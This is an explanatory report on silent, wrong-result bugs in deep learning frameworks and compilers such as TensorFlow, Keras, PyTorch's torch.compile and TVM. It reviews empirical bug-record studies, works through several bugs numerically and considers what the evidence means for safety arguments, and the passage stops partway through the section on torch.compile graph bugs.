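# Silent bugs in deep learning frameworks and compilers: what the evidence shows and how far a safety argument can rely on it

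## What a silent bug is and where it can arise

Deep learning frameworks are software libraries for building, training and running neural networks. The two best known are TensorFlow and PyTorch. They are used with compilers that rewrite a model as faster code, libraries that spread a training run over many GPUs (the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic), and low-level mathematical routines, some of them closed-source. All of this software contains bugs. Many stop the program with an error message, but with a silent bug the program runs to the end and returns a result even though something is wrong.

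*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) defines a silent bug as one that leads to wrong computation or behaviour without a crash, a hang or an error message. This covers more than wrong numbers. The paper's examples, collected from the records of Keras, TensorFlow's high-level interface, include a progress bar that flooded the screen with equals signs and repeated evaluation calls that ran many times slower than in the previous major version. A wrong-result bug is a silent bug whose effect is an incorrect number, model output or tensor (the array of numbers that frameworks pass between computations). *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness bug" to mean only incorrect outputs of compiled models. The difference matters when comparing counts, because a count of silent bugs may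 include display and speed problems that a count of correctness bugs excludes.

A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has to address silent bugs because their effects can spread unnoticed. Engineers know when a training job crashes, and they lose mostly time and money. But if a routine returns a wrong tensor, the next routine uses it as input, and nobody has a particular reason to look for the error. It can end up in the model's weights, in the score of a safety evaluation, or in a prediction that somebody acts on. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes Amazon's system for checking the training of large language models, notes that the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) can keep falling while a run trains or serves the wrong model.

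### From a line of Python to a GPU

In one training step, the program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the targets. It then works backwards to compute the gradient, which gives how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. An optimiser moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, with the learning rate controlling how far. Several layers of software carry out these steps.

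The user normally writes only the top level, a few lines of Python that name the model's layers, the loss, the optimiser and the learning rate. Bugs at this level are often bookkeeping errors. Tambon and colleagues describe two Keras reports in which the user saw no error message. In one, the user set the learning rate to zero partway through training, which should have stopped the example's single weight from changing, but the weight fell from 0.90 to 0.80 at the next step and eventually reached about 0.005. In the other, a toy model's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the user saved it to disk and loaded it again.

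Below the interface, each layer of the model breaks down into operators, single tensor computations such as matrix multiplication or convolution. An operator calls one or more kernels, the low-level routines that run on the GPU. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) notes that a convolution's settings for kernel size, stride, padding, dilation and channel groups constrain one another, and that developers write GPU kernels by hand, with intricate pointer arithmetic, to maximize speed. A mistake in that arithmetic can crash the program, or it can fetch the wrong element and produce output with the right shape and believable but incorrect values. The error may appear only for an unusual combination of settings.

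Automatic differentiation computes the gradients in the backward half of a training step. The framework records which operators the forward computation used and applies the derivative rule of each in reverse order. If one rule is wrong, the model's outputs are still correct for its current weights, but its gradients are not. For example, if a rule returns half the true gradient for some of the weights, plain gradient descent updates those weights at half the intended rate. The loss still falls. The finished model may be somewhat worse than it should have been, but the developers have no correctly trained copy to compare it with.

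PyTorch ordinarily runs a model one operator at a time, a mode known as eager execution. A deep learning compiler takes in a larger stretch of the computation first and rewrites it as faster code for particular hardware. PyTorch's own is torch.compile, which Li and colleagues divide into three parts:

- TorchDynamo reads the Python program as it runs and captures its tensor operations as a graph.
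- TorchInductor optimises the graph and generates low-level code, in the Triton language for GPUs or in C++ for ordinary processors.
- Standard compilers turn that code into machine instructions.

The captured graph can miss part of what the Python code does, or the compiler can reuse a stored graph when the conditions for reusing it no longer hold. A rewritten operator can mishandle an extreme input. When two tensors share storage, an in-place change to one should appear in the other, but a compiler that fails to track the sharing will pass on an old value. These bugs show up as a difference between a model's output in eager execution and its output once compiled. Li and colleagues show that a bug in torch.compile kept a training run of OLMo, a large language model, from converging.

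The last layer is communication. Large models need many GPUs, so libraries such as Megatron-LM split the model and the data among them, and the GPUs exchange partial results. In the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. An operation called all-reduce then combines the gradients so every copy makes the same update. Without it, each copy learns only from its own share of the data, and the copies diverge. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the silent bugs it collected at this layer into wrong computation, wrong communication and missing communication. One bug selected the wrong word embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside the model) when the model was split across devices. The loss curve took 4,000 steps, more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. *Training with Confidence*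 (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that during the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, the weights diverged across GPUs while the loss curve looked normal.

Prediction uses fewer parts of the same software than training does. It needs the interface, the operators, their kernels, perhaps a compiler and, for a large model, communication between devices, but no gradients or optimiser. However, the trained weights first have to move from the training software to the software that serves the model. According to Wen and colleagues, this involves several format conversions, and a faulty one can load the wrong weights or serve a different model, usually without raising an error. Users may therefore get the wrong model even if training ran correctly.

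### A worked case: the Keras loss bug

TensorFlow issue 38596, one of the reports in Tambon and colleagues' collection, is small enough to follow by hand. Keras reports a mean loss over the whole dataset after each pass through it. The example in the report had three items. With a batch size of two, Keras processed one batch of two items and one leftover batch with a single item. Say the first batch has a mean loss of 10 and the second a mean loss of 9. Keras averaged the two batch means:

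(10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5

The first batch holds twice as many items, so it should count twice:

(2 × 10 + 1 × 9) / 3 = 29/3 ≈ 9.67

With a batch size of one or three, all batches are the same size and the two formulas give the same result. A developer who tested only with batch sizes that divide the dataset evenly would never have seen the bug.

The error can be much larger than in this example. A hypothetical dataset of 1,001 items, split into batches of 100, produces ten full batches and a last batch of one item. The faulty formula gives that item a weight of 1/11 instead of 1/1,001, which is 91 times the correct weight. If every other item has a loss of 2 and the last one has a loss of 20, the reported mean is about 3.64, but the true mean is about 2.02.

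Keras computed the gradients from the correct training loss, so the weights were correct and only the reported loss was wrong. A silent bug therefore doesn't always damage the model. Tambon and colleagues grade their bugs on a four-level scale, according to whether they affect (1) only the user interface, (2) information about the model, (3) the model's operation, or (4) its results. They put this bug at level two, the ignored learning rate at level three, and the model that lost half its accuracy on reloading at level four. Level two may be slightly too low for this bug, because it also affected the validation loss, which people use to decide when to stop training or which version of a model to keep. A wrong validation loss can lead them to reject a correctly trained model.

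### User mistakes and hardware faults

A wrong result can also come from the user's own code. To separate such errors from framework bugs, Tambon and colleagues counted a report only if the framework's developers had acknowledged a bug, someone could reproduce it, and a fix existed. This is sensible, but some cases remain unclear. One could blame the user for the ignored learning rate, since good practice would have been to use the scheduler that Keras provides for the purpose. Tambon and colleagues kept the case because Keras accepted the user's method without a warning and no documentation ruled it out.

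Faulty hardware can produce the same symptom even when the code is correct. A defective processor may miscalculate only at certain temperatures or under certain loads, and engineers call the result silent data corruption. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists it among the "implicit failures" of large training runs, which also include hangs and training that deviates unexpectedly. A software bug will tend to recur on another machine running the same version with the same inputs, whereas errors from a defective chip arise only on the machine that contains it. Engineers who see a strange loss curve in a run over thousands of GPUs can't tell at first whether a software bug or a defective chip caused it.

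### Rounding, tolerance and the test oracle

Two correct programs can also get different results from the same numbers, for example by adding them in a different order. Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Just above 16,777,216 (2 to the power of 24), it can represent only every second whole number. If one program adds 1 to 16,777,216, float32 can't represent the exact answer, 16,777,217, so the computer rounds it back to 16,777,216. Adding another 1 gives 16,777,216 again. If a second program adds the two ones first and then adds the 2 to 16,777,216, it gets 16,777,218.

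GPUs add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and the order affects rounding, so small differences in results are very common. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a documentation page last updated in January 2026, does not guarantee bit-for-bit agreement between CPUs and GPUs, between releases, or between a computation on a whole batch and the same computation on one item. Some of the documented behaviour looks like a bug. For example, multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix may change it in a reduced-precision mode on recent Nvidia GPUs. The page also warns that equation solvers may silently return incorrect results for matrices that are close to having no inverse. This is a known limit of the method, not a defect in the code, but it affects a product that relies on the result just as a bug would.

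Tests therefore allow some difference, the tolerance. The rule in PyTorch's *torch.testing* module accepts a result if

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

where atol is an absolute allowance and rtol a relative one. For float32 the defaults are 0.00001 and 0.0000013. With an expected value of 16,777,218, the test allows a difference of about 21.8. The harmless discrepancy of 2 passes, as it should. A result that is 20 too low because a kernel skipped some of its input passes too. The Keras bug, on the other hand, would have failed by a wide margin: around 9.67 the rule allows about 0.00002, and the error was 0.17.

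How wide a tolerance should be is less settled than one might assume from the precise default values. The blogger drisspg (2025) calculated the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause and found that PyTorch's float32 default is about 22 times that size. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the default is 1.6%, about four times the largest single-rounding error. He looked for a derivation of the defaults and didn't find one. There is good reason to allow for more than one rounding, since errors accumulate as numbers pass through a model. Jiang and colleagues, in their work on TTrace, therefore reject any single fixed threshold and estimate the expected rounding error for each model. The two bugs they plotted caused errors around a hundred times the basic rounding error of bfloat16, which makes them easy to distinguish from rounding. A bug with a smaller effect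 would be harder to distinguish, and a tolerance wide enough to prevent false alarms may let it through.

A tolerance also needs an expected value, which for silent bugs is usually harder to determine. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for the rule that decides whether an output is right. For crashes the oracle is simple, since any crash is a failure. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, sort silent bugs into nine types and find a general oracle for only one of them, wrong gradients, which a test can check by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the output changes. Three more types have a partial oracle, which is to run the same computation in two ways, for instance eager and compiled, and check whether the numbers agree. For the other five, which include plain wrong outputs, someone has to work out the right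 answer case by case.

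## Bug-record studies of TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and similar frameworks

A user's report of a wrong result and a developer's fix can together serve as a test oracle, because the two people agree that the output was wrong and on what it should have been. TensorFlow, PyTorch and other frameworks keep these records publicly on GitHub. Several research groups have read hundreds or thousands of them and counted the kinds of bug they describe. Nearly all the records date from 2015 to 2021, and the latest is from October 2022. PyTorch released torch.compile in 2023, so the counts describe an older generation of the software. Later studies, such as the one on PyTorch's compiler by Li and colleagues (2026), partly cover code that did not exist when these records were made.

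### From a bug tracker to a sample

Researchers can use two kinds of GitHub record, issues and pull requests. An issue is a report of a problem, usually from a user, and often includes code to reproduce it. A pull request is a proposed change to the source code, which developers merge if they approve it. Researchers normally take only closed issues or merged pull requests, because an open report may turn out to be a misunderstanding and has no fix to inspect. They filter these by label or keyword, read the remaining records, discard any that aren't bugs, and classify each bug by symptom, cause and location.

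A pull request contains the exact code change but may include little about what the user saw. Jia, Zhong and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Bugs inside TensorFlow*, examined 202 fixes made between December 2017 and March 2019, of which only 84 came with a bug report. For the other 118, the two graduate students who did the labelling had to work out the symptom from the title, the discussion and the code. Tambon and colleagues used issues instead, because a silent bug has no obvious symptom and the user's description matters more. But they could find a precise fix in the code for only 29 of their 77 bugs.

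Their selection is a good example of how much reading such a study takes. A search for closed TensorFlow issues with the labels for "bug" and "Keras" returned 1,168. Three of the researchers read all of them independently and voted on whether each was a real bug, reproducible, silent and eventually fixed. The votes came out as follows:

- 1,032 issues got no votes, and the group discarded them.
- 41 got one vote, and the group discarded these too after a second look.
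- 38 got two votes, and 26 of them survived a discussion.
- 57 got three votes and went straight through.

That left 83 issues. Removing three duplicates, two user mistakes, and one issue closed without an agreed solution brought the total to 77.

The three readers were unanimous on 1,089 of the 1,168 issues. This is less impressive than it looks, because most issues were obvious rejections, and three people who voted "no" almost every time would agree almost every time. Researchers therefore report a kappa coefficient, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

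κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The vote counts are enough to calculate κ. The 1,089 unanimous issues count as full agreement, and the 79 split votes count as one third each, because one of the three possible pairs of readers agrees. Observed agreement is then (1,089 + 79/3) / 1,168, or about 0.955. Of the 3,504 votes cast, 288 (8.2%) were "yes", so two votes drawn at random would match with a probability of 0.082² + 0.918², or about 0.849. κ is therefore about 0.106/0.151 = 0.70, very close to the paper's 0.705. The readers achieved roughly 70% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is good, but another team could still end up with a somewhat different list.

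Kappa can also rise because the raters train each other. In *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), two people independently labeled 1,000 bugs. Their kappa was about 0.35 on the first 5% of the bugs. After a training session it reached 0.80 on the first 10%, and it stayed above 0.95 from then on. By then they were applying the same rules consistently, but a different pair might have settled on other rules.

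### How many bugs give wrong results

None of the general studies has a category for silent bugs. The closest category in Jia and colleagues' study is the functional error, where a program does not function as designed. Functional errors made up 35.6% of their 202 TensorFlow bugs, ahead of crashes (26.7%) and build failures (23.8%), where the framework will not compile. The paper also gives the share of functional errors as 39% in one place, but the shares for all symptoms would then add up to more than 100%.

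One bug in the sample returned a plainly wrong number. TensorFlow had a loss function called the mean pairwise squared error, which takes the error on each item, compares every pair of items and averages the squared differences. The report used the labels 0, 0.5 and 1, with a prediction of 1 for all three. The correct result is

(0.5² + 1² + 0.5²) / 3 = 0.5

but TensorFlow returned 0.333. The code had the wrong denominators. In effect it averaged over all nine ordered pairs, including each item paired with itself, when it should have used only the six ordered pairs of different items. With n items the result was too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. That is a third too low for three items, but only 1% too low for a hundred, so a user with realistic data would have had little chance of noticing.

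Chen and colleagues used merged pull requests from June 2018 to October 2021. They took 250 bugs each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet (an Apache project) and Deeplearning4j, or DL4J, a framework written largely in Java. Across the four, the symptoms were:

- crash: 514
- incorrect functionality: 243
- build failure: 188
- poor performance: 21
- hang: 3
- not reported: 31

Incorrect functionality means that the framework behaves wrongly without crashing. Of these 243 bugs, 115 produced wrong intermediate values, 105 produced wrong predictions and 23 produced a wrong model structure. Users observed 154 of them during training, where an error can take hours or days to show. The category is close to "silent bug" but not identical. Thirteen of the 243 came from incorrect wording in error messages, so the user did see a message. Tambon and colleagues also count slow performance as silent, which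 Chen and colleagues treat as a separate category.

PyTorch had the most bugs of this type, 79 out of 250, and TensorFlow the fewest, with 43. Chen and colleagues traced most of PyTorch's wrong intermediate values to work on its support for ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, which partly explains its higher count. The way they chose the PyTorch sample may also have affected the count. They found only 307 candidate pull requests in 40 months, for a project that had more than 19,000 closed issues by late 2022. The search probably missed a large part of PyTorch's bug fixes, and nobody knows whether the missing ones have the same mix of symptoms.

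Functional errors made up 32.0% of the bugs in a second PyTorch sample, close to the 31.6% in Chen and colleagues' PyTorch sample. The second sample comes from *An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch* (2023), in which Ho, Majdinasab and colleagues set out to repeat Jia and colleagues' TensorFlow study. From the 19,373 issues that PyTorch had closed by 20 October 2022, they kept the 2,205 that a team member had reviewed and that had a linked pull request. They sorted these by the number of emoji reactions from other users, read down from the top until they had 200 bugs, and later dropped six, leaving 194.

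I expect sorting by reactions to under-represent silent bugs, since people react to problems they have run into and recognised. The sorting may also explain why performance problems are much more common here (12.9%) than among Jia and colleagues' TensorFlow fixes (1.5%). So the match between the two PyTorch figures is encouraging but could be a coincidence. Some bugs in Ho and colleagues' sample show how hard a fault can be to notice. In one, the numerical library NumPy supplied the same random numbers for every batch. In another, copying an object left out its stored gradients.

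In *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in Deep Learning Frameworks*, Du, Sui and colleagues (2022) studied what triggers bugs. They collected 3,555 closed reports from TensorFlow, MXNet and PaddlePaddle, a framework from the Chinese company Baidu. All were labelled "bug", but fewer than half overall described one (41.7% for TensorFlow, 45.5% for MXNet and 50.6% for PaddlePaddle). The rest were mostly feature requests, installation problems, duplicates, or reports with too little information to judge.

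The real bugs were classified as either Bohrbugs, which appear every time under the same simple conditions, or Mandelbugs, which depend on complicated conditions such as timing, the order of operations or a slow build-up of errors in memory. Bohrbugs made up between 69% and 78% of the bugs in each framework. This is mildly good news for testing, because a test that uses the right input and checks the result properly will catch a Bohrbug every time, whereas it can miss a Mandelbug many times. One Mandelbug in PaddlePaddle caused incorrect predictions when the model ran on several GPUs.

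Judging from the bar chart in Du and colleagues' study, about 23% of Bohrbugs in TensorFlow, 27% in MXNet and 15% in PaddlePaddle produced wrong output. For Mandelbugs, the shares are about 4%, 21% and 11%. These figures are slightly low because the study recorded only the most severe effect of each bug and ranked crashes, hangs and failed operations above wrong output. A bug that corrupted a result and then crashed the program was therefore counted as a crash.

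| Study | Framework | Category | Count and denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | TensorFlow | Functional error | 72 of 202 fixed bugs | 35.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | TensorFlow | Incorrect functionality | 43 of 250 fixed bugs | 17.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | PyTorch | Incorrect functionality | 79 of 250 fixed bugs | 31.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | MXNet | Incorrect functionality | 56 of 250 fixed bugs | 22.4% |
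| Chen and colleagues | DL4J | Incorrect functionality | 65 of 250 fixed bugs | 26.0% |
| Ho and colleagues | PyTorch | Functional error | 62 of 194 fixed bugs | 32.0% |
| Du and colleagues | TensorFlow | Wrong output | share of 745 Bohrbugs | about 23% |
| Du and colleagues | MXNet | Wrong output | share of 270 Bohrbugs | about 27% |
| Du and colleagues | PaddlePaddle | Wrong output | share of 152 Bohrbugs | about 15% |
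| Tambon and colleagues | Keras in TensorFlow | Reproducible silent bug | 77 of 1,168 closed issues | 6.6% |

The two estimates for fixed TensorFlow bugs, 35.6% and 17.2%, are too far apart for chance to explain. If both were random samples, their margins of error would be about seven and five percentage points. TensorFlow may have changed between March 2019, when one sample ends, and August 2020, when the other starts. The teams also categorized bugs differently. For instance, Jia and colleagues have a separate category for warnings and poor code style, which Chen and colleagues lack.

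Counting build failures as bugs also changes the shares. Du and colleagues do not count them, but the other general studies do. Build failures do not affect someone who already has a working copy of the framework, so for that user they should be left out of the total. Without them, functional errors rise to 46.8% of the bugs in Jia and colleagues' sample and 36.0% in Ho and colleagues', and incorrect functionality rises to 29.9% of Chen and colleagues' bugs across the four frameworks. Across these studies, somewhere between a sixth and a half of the known, fixed bugs led to wrong behaviour without a crash, depending on the framework, the sample and the definition.

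The 6.6% for Keras, an apparent outlier, has a different denominator and numerator from the figures in the general studies. The denominator of 1,168 issues includes everything labelled "bug", and Du and colleagues' work suggests that most of those were not bugs. If their 41.7% for TensorFlow also holds for its Keras issues, about 487 of the 1,168 were real bugs and the silent share is nearer 16%. This correction is rough because nobody has measured the proportion for Keras issues separately. The numerator leaves out any silent bug that nobody could reproduce or fix, but includes display errors and slow performance. The general studies count display errors inconsistently and mostly put slow performance in other categories. So 77 of 1,168 is the yield of a careful search through an issue tracker, not an estimate of how often a Keras bug is silent.

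All of these shares also cover only the bugs that people found. Users notice a crash more easily than a slightly wrong number, so the true proportion of silent bugs is probably higher.

### Which causes and components lead to wrong results

The most common cause in Chen and colleagues' data was an incorrectly implemented algorithm, which caused 152 of the 1,000 bugs. In 121 of these, the algorithm was specific to deep learning, such as calculating gradients or merging several operations into one. Type issues were next with 142 bugs, 100 of which involved the type of number a tensor holds. Misconfiguration caused 134, mismatched tensor shapes 122, and incorrect use of one part of the framework by another 118.

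For silent bugs, this ranking is somewhat misleading. Only 3 of the 134 misconfigurations led to incorrect functionality, because nearly all of them stopped the framework from building. Of the 152 faulty algorithms, 40 (26%) led to incorrect functionality. Numerical issues, such as a wrong operator or an overflow, were among the rarer causes but the most likely to have this effect, with 21 of 34 (62%) doing so. In one numerical bug in MXNet, the code should have added a negative index to the length of the dimension to get a positive index, but it subtracted it instead. For a dimension of length 10 and an index of −3, the correct position is 7, but the faulty code computed 13.

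Errors you would expect to cause a crash can also be silent. Mismatched tensor shapes led to 80 crashes and 39 cases of incorrect functionality. In one of the 39, PyTorch's two-dimensional convolution padded the wrong dimensions of the image and passed wrong values to the rest of the model.

Chen and colleagues also divided the source code of each framework into five levels and recorded where the fix was:

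- **User-level API (193 bugs)**: the functions that users call to prepare data and to build, train and deploy a model.
- **Graph-level implementation (175)**: the code that turns a model into a graph of operations, rewrites it to run faster and executes it.
- **Operation implementation (260)**: the individual operators, such as convolution.
- **General utility (158)**: data structures and functions that the other levels share.
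- **Environment-dependent processing (59)**: the connection to particular hardware and operating systems.

These add up to 845, because configuration files do not belong to any level. Operators have the largest share, at 30.8%, but they also contain a lot of code, and Chen and colleagues did not calculate bugs per line. The counts cover all symptoms, so they don't show where the silent bugs are. Jia and colleagues provide a little more evidence on this. The directory with TensorFlow's core algorithms held only 11.8% of the bugs they studied, but functional errors made up a larger share of bugs there than overall. The directory with the most bugs (34.9%) held new features, mostly from outside contributors, that were not yet fully part of TensorFlow.

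Comparing the problems of different frameworks is harder. Ho and colleagues used Jia and colleagues' categories to do this and found large differences. Wrong initialisation or processing of data caused 22% of the TensorFlow bugs but 2% of the PyTorch ones, while errors in program logic caused 10% and 26% respectively. These differences may be real, but different people classified the bugs in each study, and they could have put the same kind of bug in different categories. For example, a variable that gets the wrong starting value because of a logic mistake could fit either one.

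Chen and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the four frameworks they studied have a lot in common, because the rank correlations between them for symptoms and for causes are all above 0.8. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the categories, so it can be high even though PyTorch's share of incorrect-functionality bugs is nearly twice TensorFlow's.

### The 77 silent bugs in Keras

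Of these groups, only Tambon and colleagues looked specifically at silent bugs. They had no existing categories, so they read the reports and grouped them by what the user's program did wrong.

| Effect | Bugs | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 23 | 29.9% | Incorrect computation, for example of gradients or the loss |
| Wrong parameter setting | 16 | 20.8% | A setting that does not take effect as it should |
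| Wrong displayed message | 15 | 19.5% | Misleading information on the screen |
| Wrong save/reload | 10 | 13.0% | A model that changes when the user saves or loads it |
| Wrong shape | 6 | 7.8% | A tensor with incorrect dimensions and no error |
| Performance degradation | 4 | 5.2% | Excessive running time or memory use |
| Wrong structure | 3 | 3.9% | A model with, for instance, a duplicate layer |

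Two of the researchers also placed every bug on the four-level impact scale. The levels are cumulative, so a level-three bug may also show the user wrong information. The line between level three (the model's operation) and level four (its results) depends on the circumstances. For example, one user in the researchers' later survey pointed out that a wrong learning rate will ruin the model in some training runs.

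Wrong calculations were the most serious group, with 13 of the 23 at level four. Six of the ten save-and-reload bugs were also at level four, and the paper's average of 3.6 for this category implies that the other four were at level three. Thirteen of the 15 display bugs were at the bottom of the scale. Wrong calculations and save-and-reload bugs also tended to be fixed sooner than display bugs.

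Engine had the most silent bugs of any component, with 19. It contains the basic classes that the rest of Keras builds on, and users are not supposed to call it directly. Layer, which provides the building blocks of a network, had 14, and Model, which contains the functions for training, evaluation and prediction, had 13. A fault in Engine can surface in any component that depends on it, so a user who sees a strange result from a layer may look for the cause in the wrong place, starting with their own code.

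Among the 29 bugs with a precise fix, the causes differ from those of framework bugs in general. Almost half (48%) came from wrong processing or initialisation of data, compared with 22% in Jia and colleagues' TensorFlow sample. None came from a badly handled corner case, such as an empty batch. At the 15% rate in Jia and colleagues' sample, there would have been four or five. Tambon and colleagues suggest that corner cases usually produce an obvious failure and so drop out of a sample of silent bugs, which seems plausible. They add that some of the difference could arise because Keras is written in Python, on top of TensorFlow's C++ code.

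### The save-and-reload bug

TensorFlow issue 42459 is Tambon and colleagues' opening example and one of their level-four bugs. The user trained a very small model on four points, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), with the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1. The label is simply the first coordinate. The model had a single layer with two outputs, one for the probability of each class. The user evaluated it three times:

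| When | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9013 | 50% |
| After training | 0.0 | 100% |
| After saving and reloading | 0.0 | 50% |

Keras gave no error or warning. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the weights during reloading, and warn that a user who relied on the reloaded model would get mostly incorrect predictions.

The loss makes me doubt this explanation. The model used cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If a two-class model gets an item wrong, p is at most 0.5, so that item adds at least −ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69 to the sum. An accuracy of 50% means two wrong items out of four, and the loss should be at least

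(0.69 + 0.69 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.35

The reloaded model had a loss of zero. If Keras calculated the loss correctly, the model still classified all four points correctly, and the fault was in the accuracy figure. This could happen if, after reloading, Keras compared each label with each of the two output probabilities instead of with the predicted class. If the probabilities had rounded to exactly 0 and 1, a point with label 0 would have outputs 1 and 0, and a point with label 1 would have outputs 0 and 1. One of the two outputs would match the label in each case, so Keras would report 50% accuracy for a perfect model.

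On that reading the bug belongs at level two, with the faulty Keras loss metric, because it affected what the user learned about the model but not the model's predictions. A developer might still throw away a good model or spend days looking for damage to the weights. For bugs of this type, Tambon and colleagues recommend a simple unit test that checks whether a model behaves the same before saving and after reloading. For this bug, the test would need to compare the predictions as well as the accuracy. If only the accuracy had changed, the developers would know to look at the metric.

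## Bug-record studies of deep learning compilers

When someone reports a wrong result from a compiled model, a developer can usually confirm it by running the same model in eager execution. Compiler bug records are therefore fairly good evidence of how optimisation changes results.

### From a model to machine code

Compilers such as Apache TVM start from a fixed graph, a complete description of the model's operators and the tensors that pass between them, with no Python code left to run. *Fuzzing Deep Learning Compilers with HirGen* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes how TVM compiles this graph. TVM first translates it into a high-level intermediate representation (IR), an internal notation in which a whole convolution is a single instruction. It then optimises the graph, for example by computing in advance any part that doesn't depend on the input. Next, it translates the operators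 into a low-level IR, where the convolution becomes a set of nested loops, and rearranges the loops to suit the hardware. Finally, a conventional compiler turns the result into machine code.

Each optimisation is called a pass. A common one is operator fusion. If a model adds two tensors and then sets all negative values to zero, the fused program does both steps at once instead of writing the sum to memory and reading it back. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* that a pass runs only if the graph contains the right pattern. One of their examples, a pass in TVM, applies only where a model rearranges the dimensions of two tensors and then joins them. A bug in that pass has no effect on models without the pattern, so a compiler can handle many models correctly and still fail on one that contains it.

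Dead code elimination is a compiler pass that deletes operators whose results nothing else uses. The survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which this pass in Glow, Facebook's compiler, deleted parts of the graph that the model still needed. The compiled model then returned unexpected results.

With torch.compile there is no ready-made graph, so TorchDynamo has to build one while the Python program runs. It steps through the program's bytecode, the simple instructions into which Python translates source code. It uses symbolic stand-ins for the real values and adds a node to the graph for each PyTorch operation it meets. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, identify three further tasks:

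- **Guards**: TorchDynamo records the assumptions behind each graph, such as the shape of an input. PyTorch checks these guards before it reuses the graph, and compiles again if one fails.
- **Graph breaks**: when TorchDynamo meets Python code it can't handle, such as a branch that depends on a tensor's value, it compiles the part captured so far and hands control back to ordinary Python.
- **Side effects**: the graph can't represent a change to a global variable or an object's attribute, so TorchDynamo notes the change and applies it after the graph has run.

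A component called AOTAutograd then builds a second graph for the gradients, and both graphs go to TorchInductor. A compiler for fixed graphs doesn't have to follow a running Python program, so it avoids most of the difficulties of capturing a graph.

### TVM, Glow and nGraph

Shen, Ma and colleagues published the first systematic study of these bugs, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Compiler Bugs* (ESEC/FSE 2021). They analysed 603 bugs in TVM, Glow and Intel's nGraph and classified each by symptom, root cause and compilation stage.

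Crashes and wrong code were the most common symptoms in the compiler studies that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues surveyed. In their later study of torch.compile, Li and colleagues cite the 2021 study by Shen, Ma and colleagues for 151 bugs with incorrect outputs out of 575 (26.3%). The 2021 study analysed 603 bugs, so the total of 575 perhaps leaves out 28 with no clear symptom. If the count of 151 is right, it is 25.0% of all 603, so about a quarter of the bugs gave wrong outputs with either total.

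Ma and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with the 2021 study, found that high-level IR optimisation had the most bugs of any stage, with 44.92% of the total. In this stage, the compiler fuses, folds and deletes operators. The figure covers bugs with all symptoms, so it doesn't show that silent bugs were concentrated there too.

Nearly 20% of the bugs involved types, especially those of tensors. A tensor's type includes the kind of number it holds, which a compiler has to work out for every intermediate result. A mistake can stop compilation, but it can also go unnoticed. For example, if a compiler stores a 64-bit integer in 32 bits, 3,000,000,000 becomes −1,294,967,296. Positive values up to 2,147,483,647 remain correct, so a test that uses only small numbers would pass.

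### Wrong results in torch.compile

PyTorch's developers give a high-priority label to issues that need extra attention. Li and colleagues examined the 296 reports with this label from the year to 19 April 2025. Of these, 138 (46.6%) were about torch.compile, more than for any other component. In 57 of the 138 (41.3%), a compiled model returned incorrect outputs. Only crashes were more common, with 58 cases.

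The study also examines causes more closely in 116 confirmed wrong-result bugs of any priority, selected from 2,542 closed issues that mention torch.compile, covering April 2023 to April 2025.

| Group | Subcategory | Bugs | Share | Most common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Capturing the meaning of the program | 18 | 15.5% | Incomplete tracing of the user's own code |
| Graph | Reusing stored graphs | 5 | 4.3% | Faulty guards |
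| Operator | Rewriting operators as simpler ones | 21 | 18.1% | The new version computes something different |
| Operator | Generating low-level code | 23 | 19.8% | Unstable or imprecise arithmetic |
| Memory | In-place operations | 25 | 21.6% | Losing track of shared storage |
| Memory | Memory layout | 14 | 12.1% | No check that the layout suits the next operator |
| Other | Precision, configuration, external libraries | 10 | 8.6% | Varies |

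Operator bugs make up 37.9% of the total, memory bugs 33.6% and graph bugs 19.8%.

### Graph bugs and the stale cached graph

Half of the 18 capture bugs arose because TorchDynamo did not fully trace the user's own functions or calls to outside libraries. In four, torch.compile left out an operation it didn't support instead of leaving that part to ordinary Python. The other five came from overly aggressive optimisation. In one kind, similar to the Glow bug, torch.compile can delete the call that sets the seed of the random number generator. The call looks like dead code because no later operator uses its result, but without it the program draws different random numbers.

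Li and colleagues' main example of a capture bug uses a PyTorch feature that intercepts operations as they run. The user had set it to replace every addition with a multiplication, and the model computed x + x for x = 3. The correct result was therefore 9, but torch.compile missed the replacement and the compiled model returned 6. Testing with x = 2 would not have exposed the bug, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4.

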